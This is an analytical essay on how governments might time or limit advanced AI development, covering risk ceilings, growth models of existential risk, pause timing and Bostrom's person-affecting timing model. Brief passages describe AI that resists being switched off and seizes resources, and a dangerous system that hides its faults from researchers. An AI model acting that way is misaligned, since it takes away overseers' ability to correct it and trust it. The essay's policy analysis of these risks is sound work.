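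A limit on total risk makes most sense if officials set it before the first release, when none of the risk has been taken yet. If they expect 100 releases and want to keep the total risk below 1%, they can allow each model a risk of 0.01%. They would then have no reason to treat the eleventh model differently from the first. However, someone would need to be able to distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

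## When the danger comes from the AI and when it does not

A limit on the total risk from AI has to take into account the dangers that AI might remove. The same rule can lead officials to opposite policies if they consider only the dangers AI creates or only those it might remove.

### How the choice reverses

Suppose no other catastrophe threatens civilisation, so state C disappears from the decision table. The worst scores are then 0 for proceeding, 40 for staging and 60 for stopping, so maximin favours stopping. Suppose instead that C is possible but everyone knows the AI will be controllable, so state B disappears. The worst scores are then 90 for proceeding, 60 for staging and 0 for stopping, so maximin favours proceeding.

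| Policy | Worst score with all three states | Worst score if only the AI is dangerous (no C) | Worst score if only other things are dangerous (no B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Proceed in stages | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Stop | 0 | 60 | 0 |

If B is ruled out, proceeding has the highest score in both remaining states, so it is the best choice under any reasonable rule. If C is ruled out instead, the best choice depends on the rule. Staging is still best under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 40 for stopping and 60 for proceeding. Under the expected value rule, proceeding is best if B is less than 20% likely, staging is best between 20% and 60%, and stopping is best above 60%.

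The reversal could easily divide a government. If a technology minister worried about uncontrollable AI and a health minister worried about pandemics both applied maximin correctly, the first would, out of caution, recommend a ban, and the second would want the AI built at once for the same reason.

### Where the danger could come from

State B covers only the loss of human control over AI, which can be both a transition risk and a state risk. Nuclear weapons carry both kinds of risk. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the unexpected fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The danger of that surprise was a transition risk that ended with the test, while the danger of nuclear war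 is a state risk that lasts as long as the arsenals do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models loss of control in both ways. Training a stronger model is risky because nobody yet knows its properties, and every month a dangerous model stays in use gives it more chances to act against its developers.

Loss of control is the standard example of a decisive risk in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The usual argument is that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone for these reasons, without malice.

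Misuse is a separate danger because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a terrorist. State A in the decision table is therefore safe only if dangerous people can't get hold of the AI. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh notes that terrorists carried out 33 known attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, killing nine people. He concludes that they lacked capability rather than motivation, and warns that AI could supply some of the missing knowledge and engineering skill. Misuse is a state risk because it lasts as long as attackers can use such systems and defences remain inadequate.

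AI could also do gradual damage, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes. The harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Society might survive each one alone, but a country whose citizens no longer trust its elections, banks or news would cope badly with a war or a financial crisis. The hypothesis depends on damage building up faster than institutions can repair it. If society recovers between shocks, the harms are still serious but don't add up to an existential catastrophe.

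Some philosophers object that this stretches the concept of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". The disagreement matters less to a government than it might seem, because civilisation is permanently lost in both accounts, but the remedies differ. Vredenburgh points out that accumulative risk would continue even if AI's capabilities stopped improving, because the danger comes from how widely society uses AI and how closely its systems depend on one another. A ban on training larger models would therefore leave much of this danger in place.

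Competition makes all these dangers worse. A company or country that fears losing a race has a reason to skip safety tests, and a government that fears a rival's AI might start a war to stop its development. Competition can also make delay pointless, because if one country waits alone, another may build the dangerous system instead.

AI could raise or lower other existential risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives as one reason for developing safe AI that it could automate measures against other catastrophes. It might detect a new disease early and speed up the design of a vaccine. But an AI that helped a country find its enemy's missile submarines could make a nuclear first strike more tempting. State C represents only the case in which AI lowers other risks. If advanced AI would increase the danger of nuclear war, delaying it would reduce both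 that danger and the risk from AI itself, with no trade-off between them.

### Why faster progress can make civilisation safer

If the helpful effects are large enough, slowing technology could increase the chance of catastrophe. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how this can happen when there is only state risk. In their model, the hazard rate, *δ*(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and humanity passes through the levels in a fixed order.

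Write *Ȧ* for the speed of progress. Crossing a small step in technology, d*A*, takes d*A*/*Ȧ* years, and the risk of that step is the hazard rate multiplied by this time. Adding up all the steps gives the cumulative risk:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

The probability that civilisation survives is *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative risk. Speed appears only in the denominator of *X*, so doubling the speed at every level of technology halves *X*.

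For example, suppose humanity has to pass through three levels of technology with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% a year, after which it is safe. If each level lasts 50 years, *X* is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the chance of survival is about 70%. If progress is twice as fast, *X* is 0.175 and the chance of survival is about 84%. But people would see the hazard rate jump to 0.5% after 25 years instead of 50, and could easily conclude that faster progress had made civilisation less likely to survive.

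A temporary pause only adds risk in this model. Ten extra years at the first level add 0.01 to *X*, and humanity still has to pass through the more dangerous level afterwards. A permanent halt is worse in the long run, because at a constant 0.1% a year the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

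If technology never becomes safe enough to make *X* finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. Permanently faster growth might still help by making *X* finite. In either case, uniform acceleration can't reduce the chance of surviving forever.

However, "sooner or later" can be a very long time. In the three-level example, a civilisation that stopped at the first level would be more likely to have survived at any date between year 50 and year 350 than one that carried on. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. The objection holds in the model for anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries. Someone with a person-affecting view has even less reason to go through a dangerous period for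 the sake of safety in the distant future.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption in return for safety, for instance by paying to detect pandemics or banning a profitable but dangerous process. If *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard rate is

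*δ* = *δ̄* *A*^*α* *x*^*β*

where *δ̄* is a constant, *α* measures how quickly technology creates danger, and *β* measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if *x* stays the same, but it also makes people richer.

In a poor society, the planner accepts the danger because extra consumption is valuable and the future is worth less. As people become richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution, which often worsens as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford cleaner air. In the model, civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if *γ*, the measure of risk aversion, is above 1. A value above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being,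 which limits what the planner can gain from further consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 simulation sets *γ* at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of a fairly small risk.

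On these figures, an AI that brought a ten-year leap would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off risk of catastrophe above 1.1%. If it could immediately end every other danger, it would improve the odds of survival even with a risk of up to 35%. The case for building AI quickly to protect civilisation therefore depends heavily on how much protection it would bring, and few advocates of speed give an estimate.

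Aschenbrenner argued an older version of this idea in a 2019 draft: humanity might be rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Thorstad considers this the best argument that existential risk will fall, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the early model tied the danger to consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology, and a society could consume less and still invent something lethal.

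Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model answers him, because the hazard rises with technology. But they have to assume that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that a society can always make itself safer by keeping its consumption constant and spending everything it gains from new technology on safety. If that is false, the only way to avoid catastrophe is for consumption to fall towards zero. The assumption is fairly plausible for pandemics, because governments know how to buy ventilation, vaccines and disease surveillance. It is less certain for AI that escapes control, because no one yet knows what a government would have to buy.

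Wealth may also fail to make governments more careful. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The nuclear powers include some of the richest countries, which supports this objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures would overturn their conclusion if they were severe and lasting enough. They also deny that their conclusion is an argument against regulation, because faster growth makes the future safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

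### When progress itself is dangerous

Loss of control is partly a transition risk, and speed affects transition risks differently. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to *Ȧ*^*ζ*, where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress and *ζ* measures how sharply the danger rises with speed. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^*ζ*, but humanity spends half as long at each level of technology. The total risk at each level is therefore multiplied by 2^(*ζ*−1).

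If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference to the risk of reaching any given level. Jones's models use this assumption, which would be reasonable if each new AI model carried the same risk whether companies released one a year or ten. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles that risk. This could happen if faster development left engineers less time to learn from each model before starting the next. If *ζ* is below 1, faster progress reduces even transition risk.

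When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a safest speed. In this invented example, the state hazard is 0.1% a year, the transition hazard at normal speed is 0.4% a year, and *ζ* is 2. The table gives the risk incurred in making the progress that would normally take one year.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Normal | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
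| Half | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Quarter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Half speed is safest, and quarter speed is as dangerous as normal speed. If the state hazard were four times as high, normal speed would be safest. Officials would need to know only the ratio of the two hazards to find the safest speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have moved towards this framing. In December 2024 they called the supposed tradeoff between progress and survival "typically illusory". In the December 2025 version, they instead look for the rate of technological growth that minimises risk, and conclude that it "is typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk until it reaches that rate, after which people have to choose between the two.

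2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, overstates the revised result. It quotes a passage from the new version explaining that the safest growth rate can be finite when transition risk rises steeply with speed, yet it still concludes that risk should be "outrun" and calls braking out of caution a mistake. But in the example above, a society already moving at normal speed should brake.

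A good policy response can make rapid development safer. In the 2024 model, once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration reduces transition risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1). If *β* and *γ* are both 2, the limit rises from 1 to 3. This is because one safety measure can protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this doesn't apply to protective equipment, which every laboratory needs. Much AI safety testing is more like the equipment, because evaluators have to examine each new AI model separately. Legislatures also respond to danger more slowly than the planner in the 2024 model, who acts immediately.

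### Speeding up AI without speeding up safety

The most important limit on the argument for speed is that it requires every technology and safeguard to move faster together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample themselves. The hazard rate is *A* multiplied by *x*, where *x* now stands for the danger that remains after safety measures. These measures improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology, so that *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2) after *t* periods. Technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, and a higher *k* means faster growth. The cumulative risk is

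∫ (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2) d*t* = 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1

and infinite otherwise. If *k* is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster growth raises *k* to 1 or more, the chance falls to zero. Stopping technology altogether (*k* = 0) gives the best chance of the three, about 37%, because safety keeps improving while the danger stays constant. This is the exact opposite of the result in the simple model.

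Which model fits AI better depends on whether safety measures develop faster when AI does. Laws, treaties and public understanding depend mostly on how much time passes. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and better AI does not speed up elections. Research on controlling AI depends partly on time and partly on AI progress, because stronger models can help with the research and give researchers more realistic systems to study. For institutions at least, an acceleration in AI alone is therefore closer to the counterexample than to the uniform acceleration in the simple model.

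Slowing AI down can still raise the risk of catastrophe if safety doesn't improve. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes the best human experts at almost everything. He assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. One policy reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If the safety research achieves nothing, the policy raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models that are already in use. If the research works, the policy lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points across the ten versions Gan tries of how it might work.

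The timing of a pause also matters. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The early models in use during the pause pose little danger. Computing power keeps growing, so developers later move faster through the stages at which dangerous models are in use. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the models in use by then are themselves dangerous.

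The benefit of an early but idle pause depends on transition risk being no worse when progress is fast (*ζ* = 1). If it is worse, rapid catch-up after the pause could cancel or even reverse the benefit, a problem that critics of pausing call a compute overhang. Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size. They suggest that a government planning a pause should start it before the dangerous systems are in use and ensure that safety research continues.

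### How large the other risks would have to be

Delay also exposes civilisation to dangers that AI might have removed. Let *p* be the chance that AI destroys civilisation if companies build it now, and *q* the chance if they build it after a delay of *D* years. Let *h* be the yearly hazard from other dangers that AI would eliminate. Building now gives a 1 − *p* chance of survival, and waiting gives *e*^(−*hD*)(1 − *q*). Delay therefore raises the total risk when

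*h* > (1/*D*) × ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 10% and the delay is ten years, the break-even hazards are as follows.

| Chance of AI catastrophe after a ten-year delay | Other risk per year at which delay stops helping | The same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| 9.5% | 0.055% | 5.4% |
| 8% | 0.22% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.54% | 42% |

The natural risk of human extinction is too small to affect the choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. A ten-year delay would therefore add less than 1 in 87,000 to the risk of extinction, even if AI could stop every asteroid and supervolcano.

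Human-made dangers are larger than natural ones, but the estimates rest mostly on judgment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a total hazard of 0.1% a year, which matches an often-cited figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. He put the largest risk, AI that doesn't share human values, at 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and all natural risks together about 1 in 10,000.

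Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.035% a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay would reduce the total risk if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to below about 9.7%. At Stern's 0.1% a year, it would have to lower the chance to about 9.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid AI progress are 15% for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for AI-related catastrophe, which implies roughly 0.07% a year from other causes. Subtracting medians isn't strictly valid. Both figures also concern the death of a tenth of humanity, so the yearly chance of losing civilisation to other causes should be considerably lower.

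These figures make delay look worse than it is in some ways and better in others. The calculation assumes that AI would remove all the other risk at once. If it would remove only half, the other risks must be twice as large before delay does harm. AI might do little to stop leaders from starting a nuclear war, and Ord's estimate for pandemics includes some that terrorists might create with AI's help, which is a reason to delay such AI. However, a delay that binds only careful companies could make *q* higher than *p*, because less careful ones would build the AI instead. The calculation also leaves out people who would die of ageing and disease during the delay.

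On present estimates, the other existential risks do not justify hurrying if ten years of work could make AI even slightly safer, but they do count against a delay in which nobody does that work. These risks would justify hurrying only if they were several times larger than Ord or Stern estimated, or if safety research achieved almost nothing.

A permanent ban is harder to defend than a ten-year delay. If the ban removed a 10% risk from AI but left other risks of 0.035% a year in place, it would remain the safer choice for about 300 years, or 105 years if those other risks were 0.1% a year. After that, a civilisation that had taken the AI risk would be more likely to have survived. A ban that later governments could lift would avoid much of this problem.

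### Developing protection before danger

Governments can speed up some technologies while slowing down others. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research.

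In a lecture for the Australian Treasury, Leigh explains the idea with two quantities, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Risk rises with the first and falls with the second. As an invented example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year multiplied by the ratio of capability to defence, and that both will double. If defence doubles five years before capability, the hazard halves for those five years, which removes 0.25 percentage points of risk. If capability doubles five years before defence, the hazard doubles for those years, which adds 0.5 points. The world ends up with the same technologies either way, but the risk is much higher if capability doubles first.

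Markets tend to produce dangerous capabilities before the defences against them. A company that builds a more capable AI can sell it, whereas much of the benefit of better disease surveillance goes to rivals, other countries and future generations. Leigh therefore recommends that governments pay for defences such as wastewater monitoring, rapid diagnostics and vaccine methods that can be quickly adapted to new diseases. Governments could also slow the growth of dangerous capability by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Researchers have already rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments in six months for about $100,000.

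The idea suggests a fourth AI policy for the decision table. A government could hold back general-purpose systems that might escape control, while encouraging narrower ones that detect diseases, repair software or help with safety research. Suppose this policy scores 75 in state A, because most of the benefits come late, 60 in B, because nobody builds the uncontrollable AI, and 50 in C, because the narrower defences prevent the worst of the catastrophe. Its worst score is higher than staging's 40, so maximin favours it. It is also at least as good as stopping in every state, so an official considering a complete ban would have no reason to choose one.

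The score of 50 in C is the doubtful one, because it assumes that narrow tools could do much of what general AI would have done. This assumption is more believable for pandemics than for war. If only a general system could avert the catastrophe, the policy would score 0 in C, as a ban does.

It is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. Leigh notes that better biological modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. In one experiment, researchers altered the mousepox virus so that it killed every infected mouse and made vaccination ineffective. AI safety research has a similar problem. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which gives companies a reason to build stronger models. Gan notes that regulators can more easily observe how much computing power a company uses than distinguish its safety research from its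 capabilities research.

Some defences, such as DNA screening and wastewater monitoring, are of almost no use to an attacker and would help whether terrorists made the pathogen, a hostile AI designed it, or it escaped from a laboratory. Governments can fund them now without first deciding which of these origins is most likely.

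## How long to wait when delay also costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing. On a person-affecting view, such deaths are the main harm of delaying advanced AI, because it might have saved many of the people who die during the delay. A comparison between AI and other existential risks leaves out these deaths because they do not threaten civilisation.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if all that matters is how long and how well existing people live. The answer is often "soon", even when the risk of extinction is high. This is surprising from the philosopher who proposed maxipok, but he deliberately leaves future generations for later work.

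### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. If that chance never rose with age, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

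Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease may accept a substantial chance of dying on the operating table, because the disease will otherwise kill them soon. On this view, Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because refusing superintelligence doesn't keep people alive the way refusing to play roulette does.

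The 97% figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom has warned that it is not a level of acceptable risk. According to the paper, its models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each, but the calculation, if used as a moral rule, would also permit that launch because the average would be the same.

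### When to stop waiting

A government can usually delay launching the AI while researchers make it safer, and Bostrom's next model gives the best length of delay. In this model, the risk of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die at the usual rate.

Suppose the risk is currently *p* and falls at a rate *r*, people have a yearly chance *m* of dying, and a successful launch would give them *L* more years. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

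*rpL* + 1 > *m*(1 − *p*)*L*

Both sides give years of life per year of waiting. On the left are the years gained because the launch becomes safer, plus the year that people live through in the meantime. On the right is the chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the years a person could have expected from it. In plain terms, a government should wait while the risk removed by another month is worth more than the lives lost in that month. Rearranging gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

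*p*\* = (*m* − 1/*L*) / (*m* + *r*)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (to 45%, then 40.5%, and so on). The first month of waiting lowers it by 0.44 percentage points, which is worth about 6.1 years of life to the average person. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% a year because people have 40 years left on average, so a person has a 0.21% chance of dying during that month and losing an expected 700 years. The expected loss is therefore about 1.5 years, and waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to 18.6%, and the gain and loss from waiting another month are equal, at about 2.4 years each, so it is time to launch. Launching at that point gives an average life expectancy of about 910 years from today, compared with 700 for launching immediately. About a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait.

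Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the best delay. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately, despite a 50% risk. With no safety progress, an immediate launch is still best in the simple model even at a 95% risk.

The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of delay. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that period. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the stopping point from 18.6% to about 6%, which takes 20 years to reach. The best delay in this case is somewhat shorter than that, because today's population will die faster as it ages. But it is probably still much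 longer than 9.4 years, even on a strictly person-affecting view.

### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3% a year, because many people care less about years in the distant future. This makes the later centuries of a very long life almost worthless today, while an early death remains nearly as bad as before. The break-even risk for the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

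Life after a successful launch might also be better. If each year were twice as good, as Bostrom supposes, the break-even risk would rise to about 72%. But even an unlimited improvement would not always justify an immediate launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, it would still be best to wait about 3.6 years, because a failed launch would deprive people of the better life, just as dying before the launch would.

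Finally, extra years may be worth less to people who already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, which lowers the break-even risk to about 61%.

The table gives the break-even risk when no safety progress is possible and the best delay in three cases where progress is possible. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

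| Assumption added | Break-even risk without safety progress | Delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Delay: 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

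When the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is best under all four sets of assumptions. Long delays are best only when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible.

The remaining risk at the best launch date can still be large. In the 50% case, with all three complications, it is 20.6%. This result depends heavily on the coefficient of 0.26, and the estimates behind that coefficient concern ordinary lifespans, since nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. If the coefficient were 0.9, the break-even risk without safety progress would be only about 12%.

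### Who would want to launch sooner

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the simplest timing model, where the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until it is 13%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

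Many philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

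The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70. An 80-year-old would then have little claim to more years, whereas a failed launch could deprive a child of almost an entire life. Bostrom rejects this view because much of its appeal comes from the troubles of old age, which a successful launch would cure. Even with those troubles, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a year in their current health to spend the rest in excellent health.

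The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Giving priority to the worst off could also favour the young, since young people who died in a failed launch would have had the shortest lives.

### Reaching the capability quickly and then pausing

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will go faster once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after they solve the easier problems.

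In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 10% a year during that time. Once the system is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by about 48% in the first 1.3 years after the system is built, compared with 13% over 1.3 years beforehand.

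The table gives the best launch dates in this scenario, accounting for all three earlier complications. In the last column, the decision-maker can also shorten the five years of development, even to zero.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause after five years of development | Years from now to launch | Years from now to launch if development can be faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months | 5.1 | 0.3 |
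| 20% | 3.6 months | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 3 years | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the 50% case, the best plan is to obtain the system at once and then study it for about four years before launching, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Waiting is more useful with the system than without it, and fewer people die because of the total delay.

This conclusion depends on progress rates that Bostrom chose for illustration. If a dangerous system could hide its faults from researchers, they might learn much less from having it available. The plan also assumes that a finished system does no harm until its developers deploy it. If they use it internally to write code and run experiments, part of the danger begins before launch. Gan's finding that late pauses can raise the risk depends on this kind of exposure.

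The best length of the pause also depends on how the death rate changes during it. If near-superintelligent systems helped terrorists make weapons or caused a war, people would have reason to launch sooner. If medicine could reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old without the help of superintelligence, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1.

### Counting the survival of civilisation

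Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021, which Bostrom describes as a trade-off between state risk and the one-off transition risk of superintelligence. The aim in Binder's model is for civilisation to survive, so the cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys it first. The best moment to launch comes when the chance of success is growing, in proportion, exactly as fast as this background hazard accumulates. If the hazard is *h* a year, the risk at that moment is

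*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, because 1/*L* is tiny when people expect to live 1,400 years. The main difference is that *h*, the annual chance that civilisation is lost, replaces *m*, the annual chance that a person dies. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, while a common estimate of *h* is 0.1%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this change lowers the stopping point from 18.6% to 0.9% and raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 38.

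A government that worried mainly about its own country's survival would launch transformative AI sooner than one that cared about civilisation as a whole. If its country faced a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, it would launch the AI at a risk of nearly 9%. This is a reason not to let whichever country feels most threatened choose the launch date.

Most people would reject both extremes and give some weight to existing people and some to future ones. Suppose a successful launch would allow future generations to live, with a population the size of today's, for *F* years in total. Counting a year of their lives as equal to a year of ours adds

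*F* × *e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

to the average person's life expectancy, where *t* is the delay. The table gives the best delay in the same 50% case, using Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, a background hazard of 0.1%, and no discounting.

| Years of future civilisation counted (*F*) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 140 | 10.3 years | 17% |
| 1,400 | 16.3 years | 9% |
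| 14,000 | 31 years | 1.9% |
| Only civilisation's survival counts | 38 years | 0.9% |

A little concern for the next few generations therefore makes hardly any difference. But a planner who thought civilisation could last a million years, and weighted each future person at a hundredth of a living one, would in effect count 10,000 years and wait about 29 years. The willingness to launch at a risk of nearly 20% comes mainly from leaving out future people.

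The longer delays make sense only if safety research keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for decades. If progress slowed to 2% a year, someone who cared only about civilisation would stop waiting once the risk fell to about 5%. If progress stopped altogether, that person would launch immediately.

### What people want for their children and for humanity

Living people also care about what happens after their deaths. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what people value, including happy lives for their children and the continued existence of the world.

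Bostrom replied that the paper does consider families. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He said that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. This second reply is unconvincing, because a living person's wish for humanity to continue is one of the interests of existing people, and an analysis of those interests should include it.

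Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected more strongly that the person-affecting view decides the result in advance and should not guide society at all. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not endorse the view on its own, but that it could be part of a more plausible ethics and is worth working out separately. He replied to Habryka that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future.

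Habryka pointed out that governments do make some very long plans, such as storing nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years. Another participant cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. It is hard to infer much from either example. A person can care far more about their own family than about the year 3000 and still be horrified by the thought of nobody being alive then. The table shows that even a heavily reduced concern for the future can lengthen the best delay by decades if the future is long enough.

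### Whether superintelligence would extend life

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a successful launch would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it rose to only 60, the break-even risk in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 33%. In the timing model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would double to 19.5 years and the risk at launch would fall to 6.4%. If the AI neither lengthened nor improved life, launching it would endanger existing people without benefiting them.

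Unequal access matters much less to the average. If only half the population received the treatments, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 720 years, and the break-even risk would still be 94%. Unequal access matters a great deal to fairness, though, because people who never received the treatments would have faced the same chance of death as everyone else.

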